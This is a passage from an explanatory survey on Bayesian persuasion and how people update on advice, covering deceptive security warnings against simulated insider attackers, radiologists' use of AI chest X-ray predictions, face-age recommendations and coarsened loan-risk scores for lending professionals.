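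A shopper who learns only from her own purchases can stop buying permanently. For simplicity, suppose she forgets nothing, weights all cases equally, and buys after an R as long as her bad purchases after an R don't outnumber the good ones. Under the baseline rule, each of these purchases is equally likely to be good or bad. Her tally of good minus bad purchases is therefore a random walk, which is certain to fall below zero eventually. She then stops buying after an R, and because she no longer sees how those products turn out, she never starts again.

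If the retailer raises the posterior after R to ν, a share (1 − ν)/ν of such shoppers still leave eventually, which is two thirds at ν = 0.6 and a quarter at ν = 0.8. His long-run sales rate, 0.4/ν times the share who stay, rises until ν reaches 1, so he does best by revealing the state and selling 40% of the time. If each shopper instead starts with four good purchases in memory, the best posterior is about 0.63 and he sells 59% of the time.

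### Leaving a margin for a learner

Chen and Lin study receivers who learn by an algorithm instead of by human memory. One example is *multiplicative weights*, which raises the probability of an action after a given signal whenever that action would have given high utility. They treat the learner as a special case of a receiver who *approximately best-responds*, meaning that she takes an action whose expected utility is within γ of the best, except with a small probability δ. If several actions are within γ of the best, she may take whichever is worst for the sender.

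In one of their examples, this freedom can reduce the sender's payoff under the standard rule to zero. The example amounts to the following. Rain and dry weather are equally likely, and carrying an umbrella gains the receiver 1 if it rains and makes no difference to her if it does not. The sender gains 1 only if she leaves the umbrella at home on a dry day. In the standard theory, he reveals the weather, she leaves the umbrella at home on dry days because she is indifferent and he prefers it, and he earns 1/2 on average. But carrying the umbrella is never worse for her, so she may carry it every day, and then he earns nothing under any signalling rule. He cannot prevent this by adding a safety margin, because no forecast makes her strictly prefer to go without the umbrella.

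Chen and Lin's condition that each action be the single best one in some state rules out such cases. They also assume that no two actions tie for best when the receiver knows the state, and then build the margin in a general way. With probability α, the sender sets his usual rule aside and recommends the action that is best for the receiver in the true state. This costs him at most α if his payoffs lie between 0 and 1. He can guarantee his standard payoff minus

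γ/(μΔ) + δ

where μ is the prior probability of the least likely state, and Δ is the smallest amount by which the best action beats the next best when the receiver knows the state. In the running example μ is 0.4 and Δ is 1. If the receiver ignores differences of up to 0.02, the formula guarantees the retailer 75%. Setting α at 0.05 actually gets him 78%, because it cuts q to 63% and makes X worth 0.026 more than Y after an R.

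A learner fits this framework because a good learning algorithm makes few mistakes that lose her much payoff in the long run. Her *regret* is the total payoff she misses compared with always taking the best action after each signal. Suppose her regret is 100 over 10,000 products. With q at 0.6, R appears on 7,600 of them and each refusal after an R loses her 0.053 on average, so she can refuse at most about 1,900 times. That leaves the retailer at least 5,700 sales. With q at 0.5, R appears on only 7,000 products, but each refusal loses her 0.143, so she refuses at most 700 times and he sells at least 6,300. Under the baseline rule, she loses nothing by refusing, so learning does not guarantee him any sales.

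Chen and Lin also found a game in which the sender does much better against a learner than the standard theory allows. The running example is not such a game. Even if the retailer keeps changing his rule, his payoff and the shopper's accuracy add up to at most 1.4 on average. A learner who is right at least 60% of the time, as she would be by always choosing Y, therefore limits his average payoff to 0.8. Instance-based learning does not guarantee that accuracy, because a run of lucky purchases can keep a shopper buying when she should not.

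### The insider attack game

Cranford and colleagues tested how people respond to repeated signals in a game where the receiver is an attacker. Each player acted as an employee stealing data from company computers. The screen showed six computers and, for each, the points for a successful attack, the penalty for being caught and the chance that one of two security analysts was monitoring it. After the player picked a computer, the system either warned her that it was being monitored or gave no warning. She then chose to attack or to withdraw for zero points. She played four rounds of 25 trials, with new computers in each round, and earned a dollar for taking part plus two cents per point.

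The warnings followed a rule that Xu, Rabinovich, Dughmi and Tambe designed in 2015 for a rational attacker. The system always warns when an analyst is present. When none is, it warns falsely with probability

(penalty × m / reward) / (1 − m)

where m is the chance that the computer is monitored. For a computer with a reward of 8, a penalty of 5 and an m of 51%, this is 65%. An attack after a warning is then worth exactly zero on average, the same as withdrawing. This is the prosecutor's solution again, with a false warning in place of a false R. Averaged over the computers, the system warns on two thirds of trials, and half of its warnings are false. A rational attacker who withdraws at every warning would attack on the other third.

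| What players saw | Attacks predicted | Attacks observed |
|---|---|---|
| No warnings | 100% | 98% |
| True and false warnings | 33% | 79% |
| The same warnings, with the share that were false | 33% | 81% |

Each condition had just under 100 players, recruited on Mechanical Turk. The warnings deterred some attacks, but players still attacked after more than 70% of the warnings. If every warning were true, a rational attacker would attack 67% of the time, and players attacked more often than that overall. Cranford and colleagues ran the three conditions at different times, so differences between the groups may have contributed a little to the gap between the first row and the others.

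The prediction of 33% depends entirely on how the attacker breaks ties. With the computer described above, a player who ignores all warnings earns an average of 0.49 × 8 − 0.51 × 5 = 1.37 points per trial. A player who obeys them all attacks only in the 17% of trials without a warning and earns the same. The experiment found no difference in total points between the conditions. Ignoring the warnings therefore did not lower a player's average score, and anyone who found attacking more fun than withdrawing had a reason to attack. Errors in choosing cannot be the whole explanation, though, because a quantal-response receiver would attack after half of the warnings.

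### What the attackers remembered

Cranford and colleagues ran their instance-based model through the game 1,000 times to explain the remaining attacks. Each simulated attacker began with five practice trials and two memories representing the instructions. It picked the computer with the highest blended value, then calculated a new value from past cases with the same signal, and attacked if this was above zero. The model's average attack rate on each trial differed from the players' by about four percentage points. The model also reproduced the variation among players, from those who obeyed many warnings to the nearly half who attacked on more than 95% of trials.

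To match the players' behaviour, the model also had to store the outcome it expected from each attack, alongside the actual outcome. Suppose an attacker remembers a single gain of 5 points after a warning. She expects 5 again, attacks and loses 6. If she remembers only outcomes, and we ignore forgetting, the average is −0.5 and she withdraws next time. If she also remembers having expected 5, the average is 1.3 and she attacks again. The model averages her expectation with the actual outcomes, which Cranford and colleagues describe as a form of confirmation bias. In *Toward Personalized Deceptive Signaling for Cyber Defense Using Cognitive Models*, Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) report that a version without stored expectations attacked only about 49% of the time.

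The researchers revised an earlier model after seeing how people played, so the close fit is less impressive than it looks. They added stored expectations and removed a computer's reward, penalty and monitoring rate from the model's decision about whether to continue. The removal was plausible because the warning message hid this information on the screen, but both changes also brought the model closer to the data. However, its numerical settings were mostly ACT-R defaults, which left less room for tuning than many free parameters would have.

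The condition in which players were told how often warnings were false is relevant to a common proposal that AI advisers publish their error rates. A model that used the stated percentage mispredicted the attack rate by 13 percentage points, while the model that ignored it was off by four. Cranford and colleagues conclude that people did not consider the number or did not know how to use it. However, at the stated rate, an attack was worth exactly zero on average, so even a player who understood the rate perfectly had no reason to change her behaviour.

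### Warnings adapted to the individual

If each attacker acts on her own history, a defender can try to shape that history. *Adaptive Cyber Deception* (Cranford, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2020) divided the game into blocks of ten trials. In a truthful block every warning was true, so anyone who ignored one lost points and had a reason to take the next one seriously. In a deceptive block the system went back to the standard rule. Truthful blocks left every unmonitored computer without a warning, so the system used a simplified version of the memory model to estimate each player's chance of attacking after a warning. It chose a truthful block only if the attacks it would prevent later outweighed the attacks it would allow now.

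In a test with 99 players, this reduced attacks compared with the standard rule. But it only marginally reduced attacks on unmonitored computers, which were the ones the defender wanted to prevent. The simulated attackers had responded much better. People kept attacking, so the system kept giving them truthful blocks, during which they could safely attack unmonitored computers.

About 44% of the players attacked on at least 95% of trials, even though the system gave them truthful blocks almost exclusively. Indifference cannot explain this, because when all warnings are true, obeying them earns 3.92 points per trial on the computer in the earlier example, while ignoring them earns 1.37. In a survey afterwards, almost a quarter of these players said that they had ignored the warnings. Cranford and colleagues reproduced their behaviour with a model that doesn't use the signal when it recalls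 past cases. Because attacking gains points on average across all trials, this model attacked 96% of the time. More honest warnings cannot help against such a player. The researchers suggest moving the analysts to the computers that player prefers, so that attacking loses points overall.

For the other 56% of players, the original model predicted behaviour accurately and the defence worked about as well as in the simulations. This comparison unfairly favours the adaptive system, because any group looks easier to deter once its most persistent attackers are removed. A fair test would remove the same kind of player from the group that faced the standard rule, where nearly half also attacked almost every time.

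The 2020 paper on personalised signalling runs a copy of the model alongside each player. After every trial, it replaces the model's decision and outcome with the player's own, and corrects the model's stored expectation if the player's choice contradicts it. On recorded games, the model predicted between 86% and 91% of decisions correctly, depending on the round. Always predicting an attack would have been correct about 79% of the time, since that is about how often players attacked.

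The defence then uses these predictions to decide what to show. If the chosen computer is monitored, the defence shows whichever message makes an attack more likely, so that the attacker is caught and learns from being caught. If the computer is not monitored, the defence shows whichever message makes an attack less likely. In simulations this lowered the attack rate by only 2.7%, although more of the remaining attacks fell on monitored computers. The paper reports no test of this version on people.

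### Fewer warnings

Cooney, Vayanos and colleagues (2019), in *Warning Time*, proposed a simpler change, warning less often. Under the standard rule, a computer without a warning is always unmonitored. Their *two-way deception* omits the same proportion of true and false warnings. If the system shows three quarters of the usual warnings, it warns on half of all trials instead of two thirds. Half of the warnings are still false, so a warning is as reliable as before, but a computer without one now has a 17% chance of being monitored.

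This scheme is worse for the defender if attackers are rational, because they see fewer warnings and still attack whenever they see none. *Learning to Signal in the Goldilocks Zone* (Cooney, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested it on people in the insider attack game. Players still attacked in at least 96% of the trials without a warning, so the added risk in those trials did not deter them. The scheme could therefore succeed only if players heeded the remaining warnings more often. With the average figures above, the defender would gain only if the share of warnings that players ignored fell from 72% to below 63%.

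Over the whole game, the defender did significantly better when it sent only three quarters of the warnings that the standard rule called for. A receiver who acts only on the Bayesian posterior would have responded to each warning as before. These players therefore fall outside the class of systematic distortions, so the concave-envelope method doesn't work for them. Cooney and colleagues think frequent warnings had desensitised people, though the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations.

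They then trained a decision tree and a neural network to find the best warning frequency for each computer. The models learned from 17,786 decisions that players had made after a warning, and predicted attacks from the computer's reward, penalty, monitoring rate and warning frequency. The resulting schemes kept nearly all warnings on safe, unexciting computers and cut them by up to about half on tempting, risky ones. Both schemes beat the standard rule and the uniform cut over the whole game. The models were unremarkable as classifiers, and in the first round the network's 78% accuracy was no better than predicting an attack every time. But the schemes used the predicted probability of an attack, which can be informative even if it almost never drops below one half.

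A scheme that adjusted only the share of false warnings did worse than the standard rule. Its model of the attacker left out how often warnings were sent, and because players nearly always attacked when there was no warning, the scheme called for more warnings. This result doesn't show that honesty is useless, because the scheme used more false warnings than the standard rule. The obvious way to apply Chen and Lin's margin would be a fixed rule with slightly fewer false warnings than the standard one.

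The two research groups, which share several members, describe the results differently. Cooney and colleagues report that players became more compliant with experience, gradually under the standard rule and faster when there were fewer warnings. In their 2021 paper, Cranford and colleagues found only a slight and statistically non-significant downward trend in attacks over the four rounds. The 2020 paper on personalised signalling also says that the schemes for boundedly rational attackers offered no substantial improvement over the standard rule. The two accounts are compatible, because a statistically significant difference can still be small.

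### When other people read the same display

In the attack game, one player's outcome does not depend on what the others do. But users of a shared traffic map or a demand forecast for taxi drivers can make it wrong by acting on it.

Suppose 100 drivers choose among three districts, and a display predicts from past habits that 50 will go to A, 20 to B and 30 to C. If A has 60 passengers and the others have 30 each, B looks best, with 1.5 passengers per driver. Now suppose 40% of each group follows the display to B. B then has 52 drivers and fewer than 0.6 passengers per driver, while A has 2. A driver who expects others to read the display as she does should avoid B.

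Economists describe such differences in reasoning by *levels*. A level-0 driver follows habit and does not think about the others. A level-1 driver responds to level-0 drivers, and higher levels respond to those below them. *Designing Shared Information Displays for Agents of Varying Strategic Sophistication* (2023) describes a pre-registered experiment in which participants played taxi drivers for 15 trials. In each trial they used a shared display to predict where the others would go, and then chose one of three districts. The display showed what level-0 drivers without access to it would do, simulated from real taxi data. The experimenters also gave participants different levels of sophistication, which changed how closely the displayed prediction matched the behaviour that determined their payoffs.

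Repetition makes such behaviour harder to interpret. One driver may avoid B because she has worked out that the display will send others there, and another because she remembers three bad trips to B. If the designer corrects the forecast, the first can respond at once, while the second has to learn from new trips. Asking participants to predict what others will do, as this experiment does, helps to distinguish the two kinds of driver.

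## How professionals and lay users update on AI advice

A hospital that shows AI predictions to its radiologists wants their diagnoses to be correct, so the standard theory recommends showing them everything. Good's theorem guarantees that information that takes no time or effort to use won't make their decisions worse on average. If the predictions don't help, the cause must be how the radiologists use them or the time and effort needed to use them well.

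### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested how 227 professional radiologists respond to AI predictions. Most of the radiologists were from companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. They assessed chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients, giving the probability of various findings for each patient and saying whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the patient's clinical history, the AI's predicted probabilities, both or neither. The AI was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and based its predictions on the image alone.

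The largest group, 159 radiologists, read 60 patients each, 15 in each of four conditions, and never saw the same patient twice. Another 33 read each of 60 patients in all four conditions, at least two weeks apart so that they would forget their earlier answers. The last 35 read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The two smaller groups show how the AI changes a radiologist's view of the same patient.

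Most of these findings have no definitive test. Agarwal and colleagues therefore asked five experienced chest radiologists to assess every patient, and counted a finding as present if the average probability the radiologists gave it was above one half. "Accuracy" here means agreement with this panel. The main results cover two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities around the heart.

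By this standard, the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Yet showing them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Without the AI or the clinical history, the average gap between a radiologist's probability and the panel's verdict (0 or 1) was 0.226. The AI increased this gap by 0.003, with a standard error of 0.004, while the history reduced it by 0.009. The radiologists' probabilities moved about 18% closer to the AI's predictions, so they had not ignored it.

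The flat average combines gains and losses. Radiologists did better with the AI when it was nearly sure that a finding was absent, and worse when its prediction was in the middle of the range. The losses do not by themselves prove that radiologists updated wrongly, because this measure of accuracy can penalise correct updating. Suppose a radiologist raises her estimate from 10% to 30% in a set of cases where the finding is present 30% of the time. The average gap between her estimate and the outcome (0 or 1) rises from 0.34 to 0.42, although 30% is the correct probability.

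Comparing the radiologists with a Bayesian gives better evidence. To estimate what a Bayesian would believe, Agarwal and colleagues trained a model to predict the panel's verdict from the AI's predictions and each radiologist's unaided probabilities. Even uncertain AI predictions would have made this Bayesian more accurate.

### Too little weight, and evidence counted twice

To describe what the radiologists did instead, Agarwal and colleagues used a version of the Grether model in which the radiologist's own assessment takes the place of the prior:

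felt odds = (AI's likelihood ratio)^b × (her own odds)^d

A radiologist who uses the AI correctly calculates the likelihood ratio by asking how surprising its prediction is given what she has already seen in the image. One who ignores the overlap between the AI's evidence and her own compares the prediction only with how common the finding is. Of the versions tested, the second fitted best, with b = 0.26 and d = 0.88. On this estimate, radiologists treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, but gave it only about a quarter of the weight that independent evidence would deserve.

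Underweighting the AI's prediction, like a pull towards the prior, would not by itself make a radiologist's decisions worse, as long as she gives her own evidence its full weight. But ignoring the overlap between the AI's evidence and her own can move her in the wrong direction. Suppose a finding occurs in 15% of patients, and a radiologist who sees a suspicious patch puts the probability of the finding at 50%. The AI examines the same image and gives 30%. If she ignores the overlap, she counts this as further evidence for the finding because it is twice the base rate, and with the estimated b, she goes from 50% to 56%. But if the patch would normally lead the AI to predict more than 30%, its prediction is evidence against the finding and she should lower her estimate.

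This error is a form of correlation neglect, and it can do harm even when the AI always reports the evidence accurately. Suppose 20% of patients have pneumonia. A shadow appears on the X-rays of 60% of patients who have it and 20% of those who don't, so its likelihood ratio is 3. A shadow therefore raises the probability of pneumonia from 20% to 43%. A doctor who treats only when the probability is above 50% treats nobody and is right for 80% of patients.

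Suppose an AI reads the same image and reports the same shadow. The doctor has learned nothing new, but if she counts the report as independent evidence, she multiplies the odds by 3 again and reaches 69%. She treats every patient with a shadow, and her decisions are right only 76% of the time. With the radiologists' estimated weights she would reach only 51%, so underweighting the AI offsets most of the double counting. Training that only persuaded radiologists to give the AI more weight could make their decisions worse.

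Agarwal and colleagues checked whether losses occurred where this explanation predicts them. In the 22.5% of assessments where ignoring the overlap should move the radiologist in the opposite direction from a Bayesian, the AI widened the average gap by 0.042. In another 25.1%, where she should move in the right direction but not too far, it narrowed the gap by 0.095. In the rest, where she may move too far, it widened the gap by 0.032. Some of this pattern may be regression to the mean, because the grouping depends on the radiologist's unaided reading. If that reading was unusually confident by chance, her next one would probably be less confident even without the AI.

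The estimate of underweighting is less certain than the evidence of double counting. The radiologists' own probabilities were poorly calibrated, so Agarwal and colleagues repeated the analysis after correcting those probabilities to match the panel's verdicts. The version that ignores the overlap still fitted best, but b rose to 0.60 and d fell to 0.64. By these estimates, radiologists give nearly equal weight to the AI and their own judgment, and too little to both.

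### When double counting outweighs the new information

Most AI systems have information their users lack, which may or may not make up for the double counting. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, express the effect of advice as the value its new information would have if the person used it perfectly, minus what she loses by using it imperfectly. In their model, the person and the AI each draw on part of a common pool of evidence. The *overlap* is the share of the AI's evidence that she already has.

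A small example shows how this works. A doctor wants to estimate a quantity with a prior variance of 1. She has four independent measurements, each with a noise variance of 1, so the mean squared error of her best estimate is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. The AI has n measurements, and s of them are the same as hers. If she treats all of them as new, she adds up all 4 + n and divides by 5 + n. Each shared measurement enters the sum twice, which doubles its noise and quadruples the variance it contributes. Her mean squared error is then

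(5 + n + 2s) / (5 + n)²

If the AI has one measurement and the doctor already has it, her error rises from 0.2 to 0.222. If the AI has five and she has three of them, her error falls to 0.160, which is lower than the AI's alone (0.167) but higher than a Bayesian's (0.143). With a weight of 0.26 on the AI's measurements, her errors in these two cases would be 0.202 and 0.174, so underweighting reduces both the harm and the benefit.

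The next table shows what happens as the AI improves while the overlap stays fixed. Here n measures the amount of evidence and need not be a whole number.

| Overlap | AI advice makes the doctor worse | The doctor with AI advice does best | The AI alone does best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Never | n up to 9.3 | n above 9.3 |
| 60% | n below 1 | n from 1 to 5.4 | n above 5.4 |
| 95% | Always | Never | n above 4 |

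Amin and colleagues prove that the same three patterns arise in their model. When the AI's evidence overlaps little with the doctor's, even a weak AI helps. With intermediate overlap, a weak AI does harm and a stronger one helps. With high overlap, the doctor should work alone until the AI is good enough to replace her. They argue that a fixed overlap is realistic because an AI that learns more from the same pool of sources keeps roughly the same share of evidence in common with its user.

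In every row, the AI eventually does best alone. Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is unavoidable if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. This assumes that people keep treating the AI's evidence as independent of their own. A Bayesian with any evidence the AI lacked would always improve on it.

### Advice of unknown reliability

The radiologists saw a probability, but many systems give only a verdict, such as "high risk". Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, studied how ordinary people respond to such verdicts. ("DGP" stands for data-generating process, here the signalling rule.) Each of 377 US residents saw 160 photographs of faces and reported the probability that the person pictured was over 21 when the photograph was taken. They then saw an AI assistant's recommendation, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely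 Under 21", and could revise their answer. The payment rule rewarded honest reports both before and after the recommendation. About half the participants knew nothing about the AI's reliability. The others knew how its developers had trained it, its overall accuracy, and how often it gave each recommendation for people over and under 21.

The experiment produced 60,252 pairs of beliefs from before and after an AI recommendation. Participants moved most when they were nearly certain and the AI contradicted them. They moved less when they were unsure, and hardly at all when they were confident and the AI agreed. On average, they stopped responding to a recommendation of "Over 21" once their own belief was above 62%, and to "Under 21" once it was below 31%. The patterns were the same whether or not participants had information about the AI.

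Kovach and colleagues compared three models of this behaviour. The *quasi-Bayesian* model (qB) is an extended Grether model that also allows for wishful thinking. Under the *Contraction Rule* (CR), a person moves a fixed share of the way from her own belief to one she considers typical of the recommendation. Under *weighted Inertial Updating* (wIU), she moves part of the way to the nearest belief that is compatible with the recommendation, so she doesn't move if her own belief is already compatible.

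The next table gives an example for the recommendation "More likely Over 21". It assumes a likelihood ratio of 2 for qB, a move one fifth of the way to 75% for CR, and a move 30% of the way to 50% for wIU.

| Her own belief | After the recommendation: qB | CR | wIU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 19% | 19% |
| 40% | 57% | 47% | 43% |
| 60% | 75% | 63% | 60% |

Under qB, a user updates most when she is unsure, which is the opposite of what participants did. CR and wIU both predicted new data significantly better than qB, with or without information about the AI. Basic wIU has one parameter, while qB has three and CR has four, so flexibility does not explain its good fit. For individual participants, a version of wIU with a separate threshold for each person did better than qB and basic wIU, and about as well as CR.

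These results also bear on the radiologists. In the 2023 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues found that a quasi-Bayesian model that ignores overlap outperformed 11 others. Neither CR nor wIU can have been among them, because Kovach and colleagues know of no earlier application of either to data. If people follow a rule like wIU, a single number such as b = 0.26 does not describe how much weight they give to the AI. In the example, the same recommendation multiplies the odds by 4.3 for someone who starts at 5% and by 1.13 for someone who starts at 40%. But the ranking of the models may not hold in radiology, because wIU relies on advice that rules out some beliefs. "More likely Over 21" does this, while a displayed probability of 40% does not clearly do so.

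A large response to contradiction need not be a mistake either. A participant and the AI look at the same face, so the AI will usually agree when the answer is obvious, and its disagreement may then be much more informative than its agreement. Suppose that, among faces a participant considers 95% likely to be over 21, the AI says "Under 21" for 2% of those who are over 21 and 50% of those who are not. A Bayesian who knew this would drop from 95% to 43%. Kovach and colleagues show that once qB allows for this kind of dependence between the participant's belief and the AI's answer, it can fit almost any pattern except at beliefs of exactly 0 or 1, where Bayes' rule permits no movement but participants moved anyway. A participant who drags a slider to the end may not be absolutely certain, but when Kovach and colleagues tried a version of qB that allows for this, it still fitted worse than the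 other two models.

### A careful user who saves effort

Someone can also fail to benefit from AI advice without misjudging any evidence. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, study a Bayesian who receives advice and then decides how much to investigate for herself, weighing the effort against the better decisions it would bring. Advice can never leave her worse off overall, but it can lead her to investigate less and so make worse decisions, which are all that an outside observer sees.

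In one of their examples, a doctor decides whether to treat a patient. Treatment is worth 3 for a severe case (10% of patients), 1 for a mild case (30%) and −3 for a patient it would harm (60%). Not treating is worth 0. She can investigate as thoroughly as she likes, but investigating lowers her payoff by the expected reduction in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. Without an AI, her best plan is to investigate enough to treat 86% of severe cases, 44% of mild ones and 1% of the patients it would harm. Her decisions are then worth 0.36 per patient on average, before subtracting 0.24 for the investigation.

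Now suppose an AI identifies every severe case but can't tell mild cases from patients whom treatment would harm. The doctor treats the severe cases without investigating. Telling the remaining patients apart is no longer worth the effort, so she treats none of them. Her decisions are now worth only 0.30, but she spends no effort, so she is better off by 0.18. When she searched for severe cases without the AI, she also found many of the mild ones, because both groups benefit from treatment.

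Chen and colleagues prove that advice can't make the doctor's decisions worse on average when there are only two states, such as a disease being present or absent. With three or more states it can, and improving the advice may then make her decisions worse before it makes them better. The two-state result suggests a way to test their model against double counting, which did harm in the pneumonia example, where the only states were having the disease and not having it.

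The test depends on the cost of investigation, however. Chen and colleagues assume that the doctor can choose any amount of investigation, at a cost that depends only on how much uncertainty it removes. Suppose instead that a single examination reveals which of two equally likely states is true, at a fixed cost of 0.15, and that a correct decision is worth 1. Without advice, the doctor does the examination and is always right. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, she skips it, and her accuracy falls to 90%. A scan or a second look at an image often has a fixed cost like this. Radiologists also check each image for many findings at once, so their task has far more than two states.

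Data on effort are more direct evidence. The radiologists spent about 4% longer on each patient when they saw the AI's predictions, which doesn't suggest they stopped investigating. But they spent some of that time reading the predictions, so they may still have looked at the image less. Higher stakes should make investigation more worthwhile. Agarwal and colleagues offered some radiologists a chance to win a $120 bonus for accuracy, but the bonus had no detectable effect on how the AI changed their accuracy. The estimate is imprecise, and the bonus may have been too small to matter.

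A better test would hold the radiologist's own information fixed. She would read the image and record her probability, and the software would then hide the image and show her that probability next to the AI's. She would already have read the image, so if her accuracy still fell on average, less careful reading could not be the reason. The 35 radiologists who read every patient first without the AI came close to this test, but they saw the images again with the AI and could have read them less carefully the second time.

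Calibration is another way to tell a Bayesian who saves effort from a user who counts evidence twice. The Bayesian's beliefs are vaguer but still correct on average, so among cases where the AI gives the same prediction, her average probability should equal the share in which the finding is present. A user who counts evidence twice would generally fail this test. The radiologists' probabilities averaged 23%, while the panel counted about 15% of the findings as present. Their probabilities were also too high without the AI, so the test would have to compare how far off they were with and without it.

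### Did participants know enough to be right?

Both tests assume that the user knows how the AI's predictions relate to the truth. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that an experiment can blame poor decisions on bias only if participants received enough information to work out the best decision. They need to know the possible states, how the signals relate to those states, which actions are available and how the researchers will score their choices. Labelled examples can replace exact probabilities. Of 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that reported flawed human behaviour, only ten met this standard in at least one condition.

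The standard compares a participant's choice with the best choice given what she knew, not with what turned out to be true. If a forecast gives a high chance of rain, someone who takes an umbrella has decided well even if the day stays dry. Tang and Ho's urn experiment allows this comparison because workers knew the prior, the signalling rule and the payoffs.

The radiology experiment does not fully meet this condition. The radiologists knew that the AI used only the X-ray. They saw figures on its accuracy and 50 example images with its predictions, but the instructions do not mention correct diagnoses for these examples. They also did not learn how common each finding was among the patients, or how often it was present when the AI's prediction differed from their own assessment. The Bayesian benchmark uses thousands of assessments and panel verdicts that no participant saw. When deciding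 whether to recommend treatment or follow-up, each radiologist had to judge for herself how bad a missed finding was compared with a false alarm.

The AI's calibration may also have misled the radiologists. In the largest group, its predictions averaged about 31%. If this average covers the same two findings, the predictions were roughly twice as high as the panel's verdicts justified. A radiologist who took a prediction of 30% at face value would then have raised her own probability too often, even if she understood the overlap perfectly.

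Hullman and colleagues' objection does not affect the finding that the AI failed to improve average accuracy, which concerns only performance, but it does affect the explanation for that failure. Agarwal and colleagues accept this, and take no position on whether radiologists broke Bayes' rule or followed it with mistaken beliefs about the AI. Still, the radiologists had some of the relevant information. Before starting the experiment, they had to correctly answer a question about what the AI's predictions were based on, so they knew that it read the same X-ray as they did. They could not have known how much the AI's information overlapped with theirs, but they had little reason to assume that there was no overlap.

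The face experiment deliberately withholds information from participants. Even those who knew how often the AI gave each recommendation did not know that half of the people pictured were over 21, or how often the AI made the same mistakes as they did. Kovach and colleagues acknowledge that no single Bayesian answer exists without further assumptions. They treat their three models as descriptions of behaviour, so comparing the models does not require assuming that participants made an error.

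An experiment could come closer to the standard by giving radiologists a table showing how often the finding had been present in past cases for each combination of their own probability and the AI's prediction. If they then reported the right probabilities, ignorance of the overlap would explain much of the loss. If they still counted the evidence twice, the case for an error in updating would be much stronger.

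## Redesigning AI advice for the people who use it

If people use AI predictions badly, as the radiologists seem to have done, a designer can try to change what they see. Full disclosure is best for an expected-utility receiver whose aims the designer shares, but other receivers may decide better with less information. The usual way to remove information is *coarsening*, which replaces a fine-grained signal such as a risk score with a few categories.

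Coarsening is already common in lending. The underwriting software of the American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac sorts applications into categories such as "Approve/Eligible" or "Refer". In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) work out where to set the boundaries between such categories and test the answer on loan professionals.

### Pooling a disputed score with undisputed ones

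Suppose a loan officer wants to approve the applicants who will repay and refuse the others, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. An AI system gives each applicant a 10%, 40%, 60% or 90% chance of repaying. The scores are accurate and equally common. They already reflect everything useful in the file, so the officer's own impression adds nothing. A Bayesian officer would approve the applicants at 60% and 90% and be right 75% of the time.

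The officer trusts her impression too much, so her felt belief lies only 60% of the way from her impression to the AI's score. If the file gives her an impression of 30%, a score of 60% moves her belief to 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 60% = 48%, and she refuses. If her impression is 70%, a score of 40% moves her belief to 52%, and she approves. Dreyfuss and Hoong call the cases in which she and a Bayesian would decide differently *disagreement regions*. In this example, either mistake lowers her accuracy to 70%.

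Now suppose the system shows her only whether the score is above 50%. A "yes" stands for 60% or 90%, which average 75%. With an impression of 30%, her estimate is 0.12 + 0.45 = 57%, and she approves. A "no" stands for an average of 25%, so with an impression of 70% her estimate is 43%, and she refuses. She now makes the same decisions as a Bayesian. She would have approved the applicants at 90% anyway, and because she cannot tell them from those at 60%, she approves both.

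Pooling can also reduce accuracy. If her impression is 10%, a "yes" raises her estimate only to 49%, so she refuses everyone and is right half the time. With the raw score, she would have approved the applicants scored at 90% and been right 70% of the time. Pooling therefore raises accuracy by five percentage points when her impression is moderate and lowers it by 20 when it is this extreme. It improves accuracy overall if fewer than one file in five gives her such an extreme impression.

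### Where to put the cut

A sender who knew her impression of each file could avoid this loss by choosing a separate cut for each file. When her impression is 30%, she approves raw scores from 63% upwards, while a Bayesian would approve from 50%. If scores can take any value, the sender can put the cut just below 63%. She would have approved nearly all the scores above the cut anyway, so she approves the whole group, including the few she would have wrongly refused. He can keep lowering the cut until it reaches 50% or until she would no longer approve after a "yes".

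Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that when the sender knows the officer's impression, a well-chosen yes/no signal always beats the raw score if her beliefs differ from a Bayesian's. The signal also works when the officer overreacts to the AI. She may approve a score of 45% that a Bayesian would refuse, but she will refuse it if the system pools it with lower scores.

The proof assumes that her felt belief after a pooled message is some average of her felt beliefs after the separate scores. Grether receivers meet this condition when there are two states, as here, but the over-inferring technician with three possible faults did not.

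In practice, the sender doesn't know what she thinks of each file, so it has to use one cut for all files. Dreyfuss and Hoong show that the best cut is usually close to the score at which someone who saw only the AI's score should switch from refusing to approving. If both mistakes are equally bad, that score is 50%. If a bad loan costs four times as much as a good loan earns, it is 80%.

To see why, suppose the sender raises the cut from 50% to 55%. The system now advises against loans with scores between the two, although they are slightly more likely than not to be repaid. The change also makes a "yes" more persuasive and a "no" less so, which affects how often people follow the advice. If few people are close to changing their minds, this effect is too small to justify the worse advice. The result also requires that the cases in which people follow the advice are fairly typical of all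 cases.

### Five kinds of advice for loan specialists

Dreyfuss and Hoong tested this on 149 American loan officers, underwriters and processors, who had worked with loans for 12 years on average. Each assessed shortened versions of real applications to the lender Home Credit, ten for practice and ten under each of five conditions, in random order. They earned ten cents for each correct decision. Before starting, they learned what share of applicants repaid, how accurate the AI was and, for the yes/no signals, the cutoff and how well the signal performed.

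| What the specialist saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| The AI's score | 69.8% |
| Whether the score was above 30% | 68.8% |
| Whether the score was above 50% | 73.8% |
| Whether the score was above 70% | 66.6% |

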